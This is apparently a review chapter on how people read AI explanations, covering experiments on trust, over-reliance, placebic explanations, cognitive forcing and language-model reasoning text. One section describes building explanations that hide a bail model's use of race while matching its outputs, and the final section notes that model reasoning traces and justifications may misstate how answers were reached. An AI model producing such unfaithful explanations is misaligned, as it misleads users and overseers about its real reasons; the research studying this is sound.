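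When an interface shows a number without a label, users have to guess even more about what it means. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI responded to robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot displayed only unlabelled numbers. Both groups placed unwarranted trust in these numbers, but for different reasons. People with AI training tended to assume that the numbers came from a logical process they could inspect later, while people without it tended to take numbers they couldn't understand as a sign of intelligence.

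Because of this difference, the same design remedy may not work for both groups. A label such as "log-odds" could correct an expert's guess about what a number measures, but it might strengthen a lay reader's impression that the machine is clever. The finding about the two groups' reasons comes from one study. The 2020 survey, in which about half of the respondents did not understand the score axis, also fits the broader point that technical training doesn't stop people from accepting numbers they can't interpret.

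### When detail hides a mistake

Showing people how a model reaches its answer might stop unexplained numbers from misleading them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of them estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some saw a "clear" model, which showed how it calculated the price, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose flats for which both versions predicted the same rounded price, with one exception.

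A model that adds $350,000 per bathroom will overprice a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms add $700,000. The researchers included such a flat to see whether people would correct the price.

| Experiment | People | What was special about it | Did people with the clear model correct this error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
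| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no difference found with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's arithmetic with only two features understood it best, as measured by a simulation test in which they predicted its output. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, even though doing so would have improved their price estimates. People who saw the arithmetic for all eight features did worst at both predicting the model's output and estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

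Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, so they failed to notice that the flat was odd. The warning fits this explanation because it told people in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. However, the clear model in the fourth experiment had only two features, which is not much to take in. Before the first experiment, the researchers had also raised the possibility that people follow a model more readily when they can see how it gets its answer. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each give people a reason, though a bad one, for a high price. The warning would help in either case, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

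The researchers also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before estimating the price, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who knew the arithmetic guessed accurately, so the number they saw was high. In the fourth experiment, people didn't make this guess, but the effect still appeared, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

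The third experiment suggests that making their own estimate first may protect people from the problem. But its practice round also had three flats instead of ten, so the early estimate was not the only difference from the other experiments.

The effect appeared in three experiments with different participants, but the same team ran all of them, with closely related models and errors that always came from the number of bathrooms. The participants were lay people estimating prices, and someone looking for faults might use the same display very differently. The researchers themselves devised their unusual flats by looking at the model's coefficients and noticing how much it added for bathrooms.

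### Explanations without information

Some explanations may change people's behaviour without helping them understand anything. The idea comes from a social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher with five pages to copy asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed, compared with 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher said only that they had to make copies, which was already obvious, 93% agreed.

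Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with an IT background, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The first group had no explanations. The second had "placebic" explanations, which sounded like reasons but contained no information. One explanation for requesting the mother's details, for example, was that they were "necessary for the algorithm". The third group learned that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and also saw how certain the recommendation was.

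| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trust in the algorithm and its recommendations (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad for lunch | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On most of the other trust questions, the placebic and real explanations had the same median. With ten people per group, though, these results are only suggestive. A gap as large as 0 versus 4 would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if the explanations had no effect.

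The placebic text also contained a promise, though it gave no reason. It said that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise, in which case the form of an explanation would not have been enough by itself.

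*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, a later study by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, is consistent with this. They tested 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommends maths exercises. Some pupils saw a placebo explanation, which stated that the site recommended an exercise because its algorithm had calculated this, with no promise about the result. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of pupils who saw no explanation. A real explanation, which estimated how many attempts the pupil would need and showed how many their peers had needed, raised a combined trust score but did not significantly raise the answer to a single direct question about trust.

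Ooge and colleagues also cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which placebo explanations lowered people's ratings of an image-recognition system's accuracy. Of the three studies, then, one found that placebo explanations raised trust, one found no detectable effect on trust, and one found that they made the system seem less accurate. The studies differed in participants, systems and wording, and the groups in the first two were too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The claim that any explanation will make people trust a system is not well supported.

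Researchers should still follow Eiband and colleagues' advice to include a placebo group. If they compare a real explanation only with no explanation, they can't tell whether its content made the difference.

### What the explanation leaves out

An explanation can also mislead people when its content is informative and largely accurate. Designers have to leave things out, and what they omit may decide whether people trust the model. To construct such a case, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, made a model that used race and gender, among other facts, to decide whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail. They then generated if-then rules to explain it, instructing their software to leave out race and gender and to include facts that people expect in such a decision, such as previous time in jail and failures to appear in court.

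People with expertise in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing the model's real rules. At most about one in ten can have trusted the model after seeing its real rules, since 9.8 times any larger share would exceed 100%.

An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's decisions because other facts carry the same information. Suppose every member of one racial group in a town rents and everyone else owns a home. If a model refuses bail to members of that group, a rule that refuses bail to renters would match every decision while hiding the model's use of race.

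Lakkaraju and Bastani measure this match as fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

If L counts mistakes, L(E, B) is the share of cases in which the explanation E and the model B give different answers. A low share means high fidelity, which is weaker than faithfulness because it requires the same outputs but not the same reasons. Researchers who test only how well an explanation imitates the model would not detect a deceptive explanation that matches the model's outputs but misrepresents its reasons.

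Real facts about people rarely overlap so neatly, but an approximate match can be enough. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation exists if

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here E is the best explanation that may use any feature. ε_R is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that avoids the objectionable features. ε_A is the fidelity lost by explaining that substitute with acceptable features only, and ε₊ is the most disagreement that users will tolerate. If the terms for E, ε_R and ε_A are 3%, 2% and 1%, the left side is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8%. Users who accept 90% fidelity could therefore receive an explanation that omits race and still meets their standard.

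The experts read the rules correctly. They were right to reject a model that used race, but they had no way to tell that the second set of rules described the same model. Selective content is therefore harder to deal with than a confusing axis, because better training in reading charts would not help.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found a related effect without false rules. Their model used only race and gender to predict that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone would pass.

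The study had 83 participants, recruited online. Each saw eight candidates and the model's predictions, then judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and short profiles of similar candidates.

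People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the simplest screen. In the simplest-screen group, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other two groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

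The added information was accurate, but it drew people's attention away from the problem. Charts of every feature suggested that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so a participant could see Black men who had passed without learning that the model would have failed every one of them.

Correll and colleagues conclude that the amount of information increased unjustified trust. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its kind, because the third group received the feature charts and the misleading profiles together. A screen with just as many panels might have had the opposite effect if one of them had shown the model's predictions by race and gender. The fairness ratings were less consistent than the results on trust. People with more information rated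 the model as fairer across race, but the groups did not differ significantly on gender, overall bias or ethics.

Both studies support the general point that an explanation can make a discriminatory model look acceptable by drawing attention to other features. But the ratio of 9.8 and the rise in agreement with the bar exam model each come from a single experiment.

### Words beside the chart

Truss and colleagues tested whether a written explanation makes a chart easier to understand. Their 128 participants each rated the same seven charts twice, once without text and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that had been given an image of the chart and some background on the system. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier round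 by the same team, with 63 other people and an older language model, GPT-4o, produced similar gains.

People felt they understood more, but the researchers did not test whether they could read the charts correctly or predict what the models would do. People may rate their understanding lower once someone examines it, as the non-technical users did in the study by Chromik and colleagues.

The sample text that Truss and colleagues published, about a heatmap of a circuit board, runs to nearly 200 words. Yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so they must have skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart. That could be sensible if the text gave them the same information faster, but people may instead have felt they understood the chart because they had stopped trying to read it.

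The text also did more than explain how to read the charts. The researchers had told the language model to mention any accuracy improvements reported in the source studies, so the circuit-board text ended with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This suggests that the heatmap is useful, but it does not help anyone interpret the yellow patch on the board. Felt understanding rose most for this chart, although the differences between charts were not statistically significant. A fairer test of wording would give both groups the accuracy figures and vary only the guidance on how to read the chart.

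Truss and colleagues found that the people who gained the most were those who used explanation tools least often. This is plausible, but 59% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for a general online sample. Some may have had ordinary chatbots in mind.

The analysis also suggests that trust rose because people felt they understood more. Ratings of trust and felt understanding rose together, and accounting for felt understanding left almost none of the gain in trust. But people gave both ratings themselves after seeing the same page, so someone who liked the text could have given higher ratings for both. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis can't establish the cause.

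### Sliders, questions and conversation

Interactive explanations let people ask their own questions and, unlike static charts, test their predictions. For example, a loan applicant can predict how a change in her working hours would affect the result, then move a slider to check. If she was wrong, she can correct her mental model.

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 people use different interfaces to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions, and measured both their actual and perceived understanding. Interactive explanations and explanations that revealed the algorithm's inner workings both improved comprehension. Interaction improved it more but took more time. Neither the interface nor how well people understood the algorithm affected their trust in its decisions.

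That result suggests that people can learn more about an algorithm without trusting it more. With written text, by contrast, people's trust and their sense of understanding rose together, with no reliable increase in the time they took.

Interactivity does not always help, though. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people with interactive dashboards did no better than people with static charts. The tasks may explain why this result differs from that of the admissions study. Participants in the admissions study had to learn how one algorithm worked, whereas the dashboard users had many controls and had to find answers about a flawed dataset and model.

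A conversational assistant could spare users from searching through controls, because they can type a question. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, published in 2025, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju compared such an assistant with a dashboard. They reported that the assistant improved understanding and also raised trust, unlike the interface that improved understanding in the admissions study. But users of both interfaces relied too much on the AI when its advice was wrong, and a more fluent assistant based on a language model made this worse.

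In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared a wider range of designs for planning meals for people with diabetes, a decision with medical consequences. Their 108 participants, 18 per design, answered 20 questions with an AI system's help. Depending on the group, the system showed a written explanation, a picture with parts highlighted, confidence levels, questions about its own suggestion or a comparison of its past performance with the participant's. In the remaining group, participants had to enter their own confidence and estimate the AI's.

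People with written explanations gave the system higher ratings for ease, usefulness, trust and comfort than people who had to enter confidence levels. Ratings of reliability rose significantly over the session for written and visual explanations, but a separate rating of trust fell slightly in all six groups. People may come to see a system as more reliable while becoming less willing to trust it, so a questionnaire with a single measure for both could miss the change.

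The study is a poor guide for choosing a design. In its results table, the only significant fall in trust comes from the performance comparison, but in its text the fall comes from the AI's questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether visual explanations made decisions more accurate. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with the added design, so some of the improvement at the last step could have come from thinking about the same meal a third time.

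## Do explanations help people judge when to follow the AI?

Explanations can raise the number of correct decisions while making people worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Suppose loan officers predict whether each of 100 applicants will repay or default, with advice from an AI that is right in 80 cases. Because there are only two options, an officer who rejects a wrong answer from the AI is always correct.

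| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 64 | 76 |
| Officers follow the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 19 |
| AI errors the officers catch | 6 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 6 = 70 | 76 + 1 = 77 |

With the explanations, the officers catch one error instead of six, and they would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer without reading anything. A lender that looked only at the bottom row would still call the explanations a success.

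Without explanations, the officers follow 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so they have some ability to tell them apart. With explanations, they follow 95% of both and have none. Their score still rises because the AI is usually right. If explanations make people follow the AI d percentage points more often, equally for right and wrong answers, and the AI is right in a share p of cases, their accuracy changes by

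p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

When an AI is right 80% of the time, following it 10 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 6 points, even if people get no better at judging when to follow it. The same increase has no effect on accuracy when the AI is right half the time.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest measures are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. In the example, over-reliance rises from 14 of 20 cases (70%) to 19 of 20 (95%), and under-reliance falls from 16 of 80 (20%) to 4 of 80 (5%). But these rates don't show whether the AI influenced anyone, because an officer who would have made the same mistake alone still counts as over-relying.

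Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two measures that use only the cases in which good judgement about the advice could make a difference. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Using the definitions reproduced in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the measures are:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

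RSR = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Suppose that the officers' first answers are right in 52 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 13 of the 20 where it is wrong, and that no officer changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
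|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 12 of 28 (43%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| RSR | 6 of 13 (46%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. An explanation that raises one measure and lowers the other may only have made people more likely, or less likely, to follow the AI in general. The results show better judgement only if at least one measure rises and the other doesn't fall.

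*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a trade-off of this kind. When people saw explanations with examples, their RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher than that of people who saw only feature-based ones, but their RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. Both ranges are wide, so the direction of these effects is much clearer than their size.

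Both measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and this may change how they use the advice. Someone who has already answered "default" may want to defend that answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them asked for a first answer. The results of those 20 may not apply to a doctor whose software shows its recommendation as soon as she opens the patient's record.

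### When explanations persuade

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when they saw an AI's explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI alone would have done even better. In a study of income predictions, for example, people alone were right 65% of the time, the AI alone 75% and the two together 73%. As in the loan example, people could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

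The team was co-led by Gagan Bansal, who had also led the work on error boundaries. They wanted to know whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people could not improve their accuracy much just by copying the AI.

| Task | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy in a pilot | Explanation |
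|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 84% | 87% | Highlighted words or phrases |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 84% | 85% | Highlighted words or phrases |
| Which of four answers to a law-school admission question is right? | 65% | 67% | A written argument of up to two sentences |

The researchers recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, although many failed a screening test. Each participant judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The experiment measured what an explanation adds to a confidence score, which is a stricter test than comparing it with nothing.

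People with the AI's help outperformed both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words.

The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

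The results for book reviews fit this conclusion less well. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on this task. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could notice the AI's mistakes and start to rely on it less.

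Explanations may also have added little to the confidence scores. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about. A person who read those carefully and accepted the AI's answers for the rest could have caught nearly every error without any explanation.

The researchers tried to use this by highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure AI less often, but they did not get significantly more answers right. On the admission questions, someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to pick the right one from the other three.

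The admission questions test persuasion better than they test insight into a model. No available software could explain the AI's answers well, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations, arguing for every wrong option in the same tone as for the right one. The reported numbers for this task are also hard to reconcile. Only 35% of the 508 recruits, about 178 people, passed the screening, which is too few for groups of 100.

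*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports similar results. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations made people more likely to follow advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to the paper, the gain in appropriate reliance should not be taken as evidence that people could tell good advice from bad.

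### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that earlier experiments had tested explanations where they were unlikely to help. In one experiment, people guessed the calories in a photo of a meal, and the AI explained its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list took about as much effort as estimating the meal's calories without help, while accepting the AI's answer took none.

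They proposed that people weigh the effort of each strategy against its likely reward, often without realizing it. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and careful work produces the right answer 95% of the time. The table shows the expected reward minus an invented number of points for effort.

| Strategy | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer unchecked | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
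| Do the task alone | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 | 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 |
| Check an explanation that is easy to follow | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 |
| Check an explanation that is hard to follow | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |

On the easy task, this person has a reason to be careful with or without an explanation. On the hard task, accepting the AI's answer is best unless an easy explanation is available. A larger reward can also change the choice. If a right answer is worth 50 points, accepting the AI's answer earns 40 on average, while doing even the hard task alone earns 47.5 − 6 = 41.5.

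Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits a path led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied or measured | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
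| Size of the maze | 340 | The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, with no difference found in small and medium ones |
| How hard the explanation was to follow (two studies) | 340 and 286 | Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow |
| Payment for right answers | 114 | Over-reliance fell as payment rose |
| How much value people placed on explanations | 76 | People valued them more when they were easier to understand and when the task was harder |

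The total was 731 people, so some must appear in more than one row. The highlighted path made a difference only in mazes of 50 by 50, though the researchers had also expected it to help in medium mazes of 25 by 25. This suggests that people use an explanation to check the answer only when it saves them a lot of work.

The experiments show that over-reliance is not inevitable, but they used an unusually helpful kind of explanation. Anyone can trace a path through the maze without knowing how the AI found it. If the path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right, and if it crosses one, the explanation is wrong. A SHAP chart can't be used to check a prediction this way, because its bars add up even when the prediction is wrong.

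Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, a clear and faithful account of the AI's reasoning can still be useless for the decision. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A lawyer can look up the contract clause that an AI cites, but no explanation can let a loan officer verify that an applicant will repay, because the loan hasn't been made yet.

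This argument explains the maze results and most of what Bansal and colleagues found, but its "only" is too strong. An explanation can give the loan officer a reason to overrule the AI without settling whether the applicant will repay. For example, she may see that the model's inputs leave out his new job. Checking the inputs is easier than checking the AI's answer.

The argument also becomes untestable if researchers infer that an explanation allowed verification from the fact that it helped. They need to judge how easy an explanation is to check before seeing the results, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did when they compared a highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right".

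### Making people think first

A designer can make it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking, rather than making the answer easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos called such designs cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their participants changed the ingredients of a meal to lower its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Depending on the design, they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it.

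Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues note in their summary of the study, it also made people follow fewer correct recommendations. The formula for the loan officers also applies when people follow the AI less. In a two-option task with an 80%-accurate AI, people lose 6 points of accuracy if they follow it 10 points less often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Cognitive forcing improves accuracy in that task only if it lowers the rate at which people follow wrong recommendations by more than four times as much as the rate at which they follow correct ones.

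People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Users therefore have a reason to click past the step that helps them, and an experiment lasting a few minutes can't show how soon they would start.

Forcing designs may also do more for people already inclined to think than for the careless users they are meant to protect. Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that participants with a high need for cognition in the 2021 study generally performed better, although they too preferred and trusted the forcing designs less than simple explanations. Those with a low need for cognition found the task more demanding and the system more complex.

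Later results limit how far this finding extends. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their hardest mazes and found no evidence of it. Cau and Spano had 288 people decide on loan applications with different kinds of AI help, and found no difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with a high and a low need for cognition. This suggests that the trait doesn't determine who can use explanations in general. But they displayed the explanations without cognitive forcing, so their study doesn't test whether forcing favours some people over others.

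### What do the pooled studies measure?

Single experiments disagree partly because they use different tasks, so combining the results of many should help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, particularly on decision tasks. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

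The loan officers with explanations fit this pattern, making 77 correct decisions, which is more than the 65 they would make alone but fewer than the AI's 80. However, the main comparison in the meta-analysis covers AI help as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 on a different question: whether people trust an AI system more when it is more explainable. They found a correlation of about 0.2. Squaring that figure suggests that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the link "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

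The average also combines very different studies. Some dealt with interface design and others with data governance, and two-thirds measured trust by questionnaire. An estimated 78% of the variation in results was due to differences between the studies rather than chance (I²). The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular explanation would affect a particular group of users.

Even a strong link between explanations and trust would not show that explanations improve decisions. The loan officers might report much more trust in the AI once it gave explanations, but catch fewer of its errors. Greater trust improves decisions only if people were rejecting too many right answers before and don't start accepting many more wrong ones.

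Trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to a trust questionnaire and how often they followed the AI's advice, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation. Trust scores tended to be higher among people who made more use of the explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", and a company that measured success by trust would count this person as a failure despite the checking.

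The review by Raees and Papangelis addresses the question more directly because it includes only experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Seven of the studies reported that the method they tested had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect and six reported no clear effect. The methods that helped included cognitive forcing, second opinions and explanations in the form of rules. Explanations based on features or examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect.

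This count of studies doesn't estimate how large the effects were, and it includes some methods that weren't explanations. The categories can also mislead. Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty among the influences that harm appropriate reliance and cite the maze experiments as evidence. People did over-rely more in harder mazes, but the highlighted path clearly helped only in the hardest ones.

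### Who reads the explanation?

Many people don't read an AI's explanations, so the explanations can't help them judge when to follow it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants recruited online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then gave a final answer. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% didn't follow the instruction.

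This may not mean that people weren't trying, as the researchers first thought. Participants who decided within two seconds of seeing the advice were right about as often as those who took longer. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them.

This is a sensible way to save time, but when a person and the AI make the same mistake, the person sees no reason to look for it. RAIR and RSR leave out such cases, so a study that uses only these measures can't show whether an explanation helps people notice shared errors.

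When the AI disagreed with the 283 participants in the analysis, they changed their answer more often if the AI was right than if it was wrong. The results varied with people's experience of AI and with the form of the explanation, even though every form presented the same kind of information, a score for each feature.

| Group | Changed their answer when the AI was right | Changed their answer when the AI was wrong |
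|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including people with no explanation | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience of AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

The first row corresponds to a RAIR of 48% and an RSR of 66%. Text explanations persuaded people without experience of AI about three-quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. More experienced people were harder to mislead with text, but they also rejected nearly half of the AI's correct answers. Bar charts misled experienced people slightly more often than they helped.

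Spillner and colleagues report that people were 6.5 times as likely to change their answer with a text explanation as with none. This is an odds ratio, so the probability rises by a smaller factor. For example, if 40% of people would change their answer without an explanation, about 81% would with one. The figure applies to people without experience of AI.

The comparison between forms is also weak because the study did not test them all with the same AI. In the first round, which tested highlighting and no explanation, the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and worked out the feature scores afterwards. The second round tested text and bar charts, using a real model and SHAP scores. Some of the apparent effect of the text may therefore come from the different AI. The analysis was exploratory, so it is better for suggesting what to test next than for choosing an interface.

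### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

In the mazes, people over-relied on the AI less when a right answer paid more. This suggests that doctors and judges might be more careful than paid volunteers, because their mistakes matter. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found the opposite. Its 52 participants used simulated X-rays to diagnose computer-generated creatures as healthy or ill, with suggestions from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was life-threatening and the promised bonus was three times as large.

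The high-stakes group took longer to make decisions with the AI's help, but accepted more of its wrong answers. Their median RSR was 0.33, compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Both groups had a median trust score of 3.38, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the difference in over-reliance.

The two results are compatible if effort helps only when people can use it to reach an answer. Someone who works harder at a maze can trace the path until it reaches an exit or a wall, while someone who looks longer at an ambiguous X-ray may only become less sure. Johnson suggests that this uncertainty, under pressure, led people to defer to the AI. The participants had no explanations to check, so the study can't show whether explanations would have helped. It also needs repeating because it had only 52 participants.

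The study by Cau and Spano may be an example of an explanation that helps on a task without a visible proof. It compared four types of explanation for loan decisions, and none improved accuracy by the strict standard the researchers had set. In a later, unplanned analysis, counterfactual explanations seemed to help. Cau and Spano describe the benefit as greater reliance on the AI when it was right, but their figures suggest otherwise. If wrong predictions are the baseline in their statistical model, as is usual, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right.

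On that reading, counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance. This may be because people can check a counterfactual against common sense. If an AI rejects a loan but would have approved it had the applicant been slightly poorer, something is probably wrong with its answer. But participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature-based explanations. The result on over-reliance still needs a test planned in advance, because the researchers looked at several combinations of explanation and outcome, and some would appear to matter by chance.

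Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake and no special knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used novices as participants, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. An experienced loan officer might recognise an implausible explanation that a novice would accept, or ignore a good one because it contradicts her habits.

Almost all the experiments also gave people an answer that was either right or wrong, which they could accept or reject. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI often doesn't work this way. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract may keep three sentences, correct one and miss a false claim in another. A single rate of over-reliance can't describe that behavior.

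## How do people read explanations written by language models?

A language model's explanation is ordinary prose, so people can follow it without understanding log-odds. But when an explanation works towards an answer step by step, readers tend to assume that the model reached the answer by those steps, though it may not have.

Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether an applicant will repay, and the model answers yes, citing his steady job. The model might have given the same answer without the job, because of something the explanation leaves out, such as his postcode. The officer can still phone the employer to check the claim about the job, so the explanation may be useful as an argument for the answer even if it is a poor account of how the model reached it.

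### Traces, summaries and justifications

Three kinds of text can appear beside a language model's answer, and they differ in when the software produces them.

| Text | When it appears | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the final answer | Which of its many steps mattered, if any did |
| Reasoning summary | After the trace, as a shorter version | Calculations, dead ends and signs of doubt |
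| Written justification | After the answer, to argue for it | That a wrong answer could have received an equally good argument |

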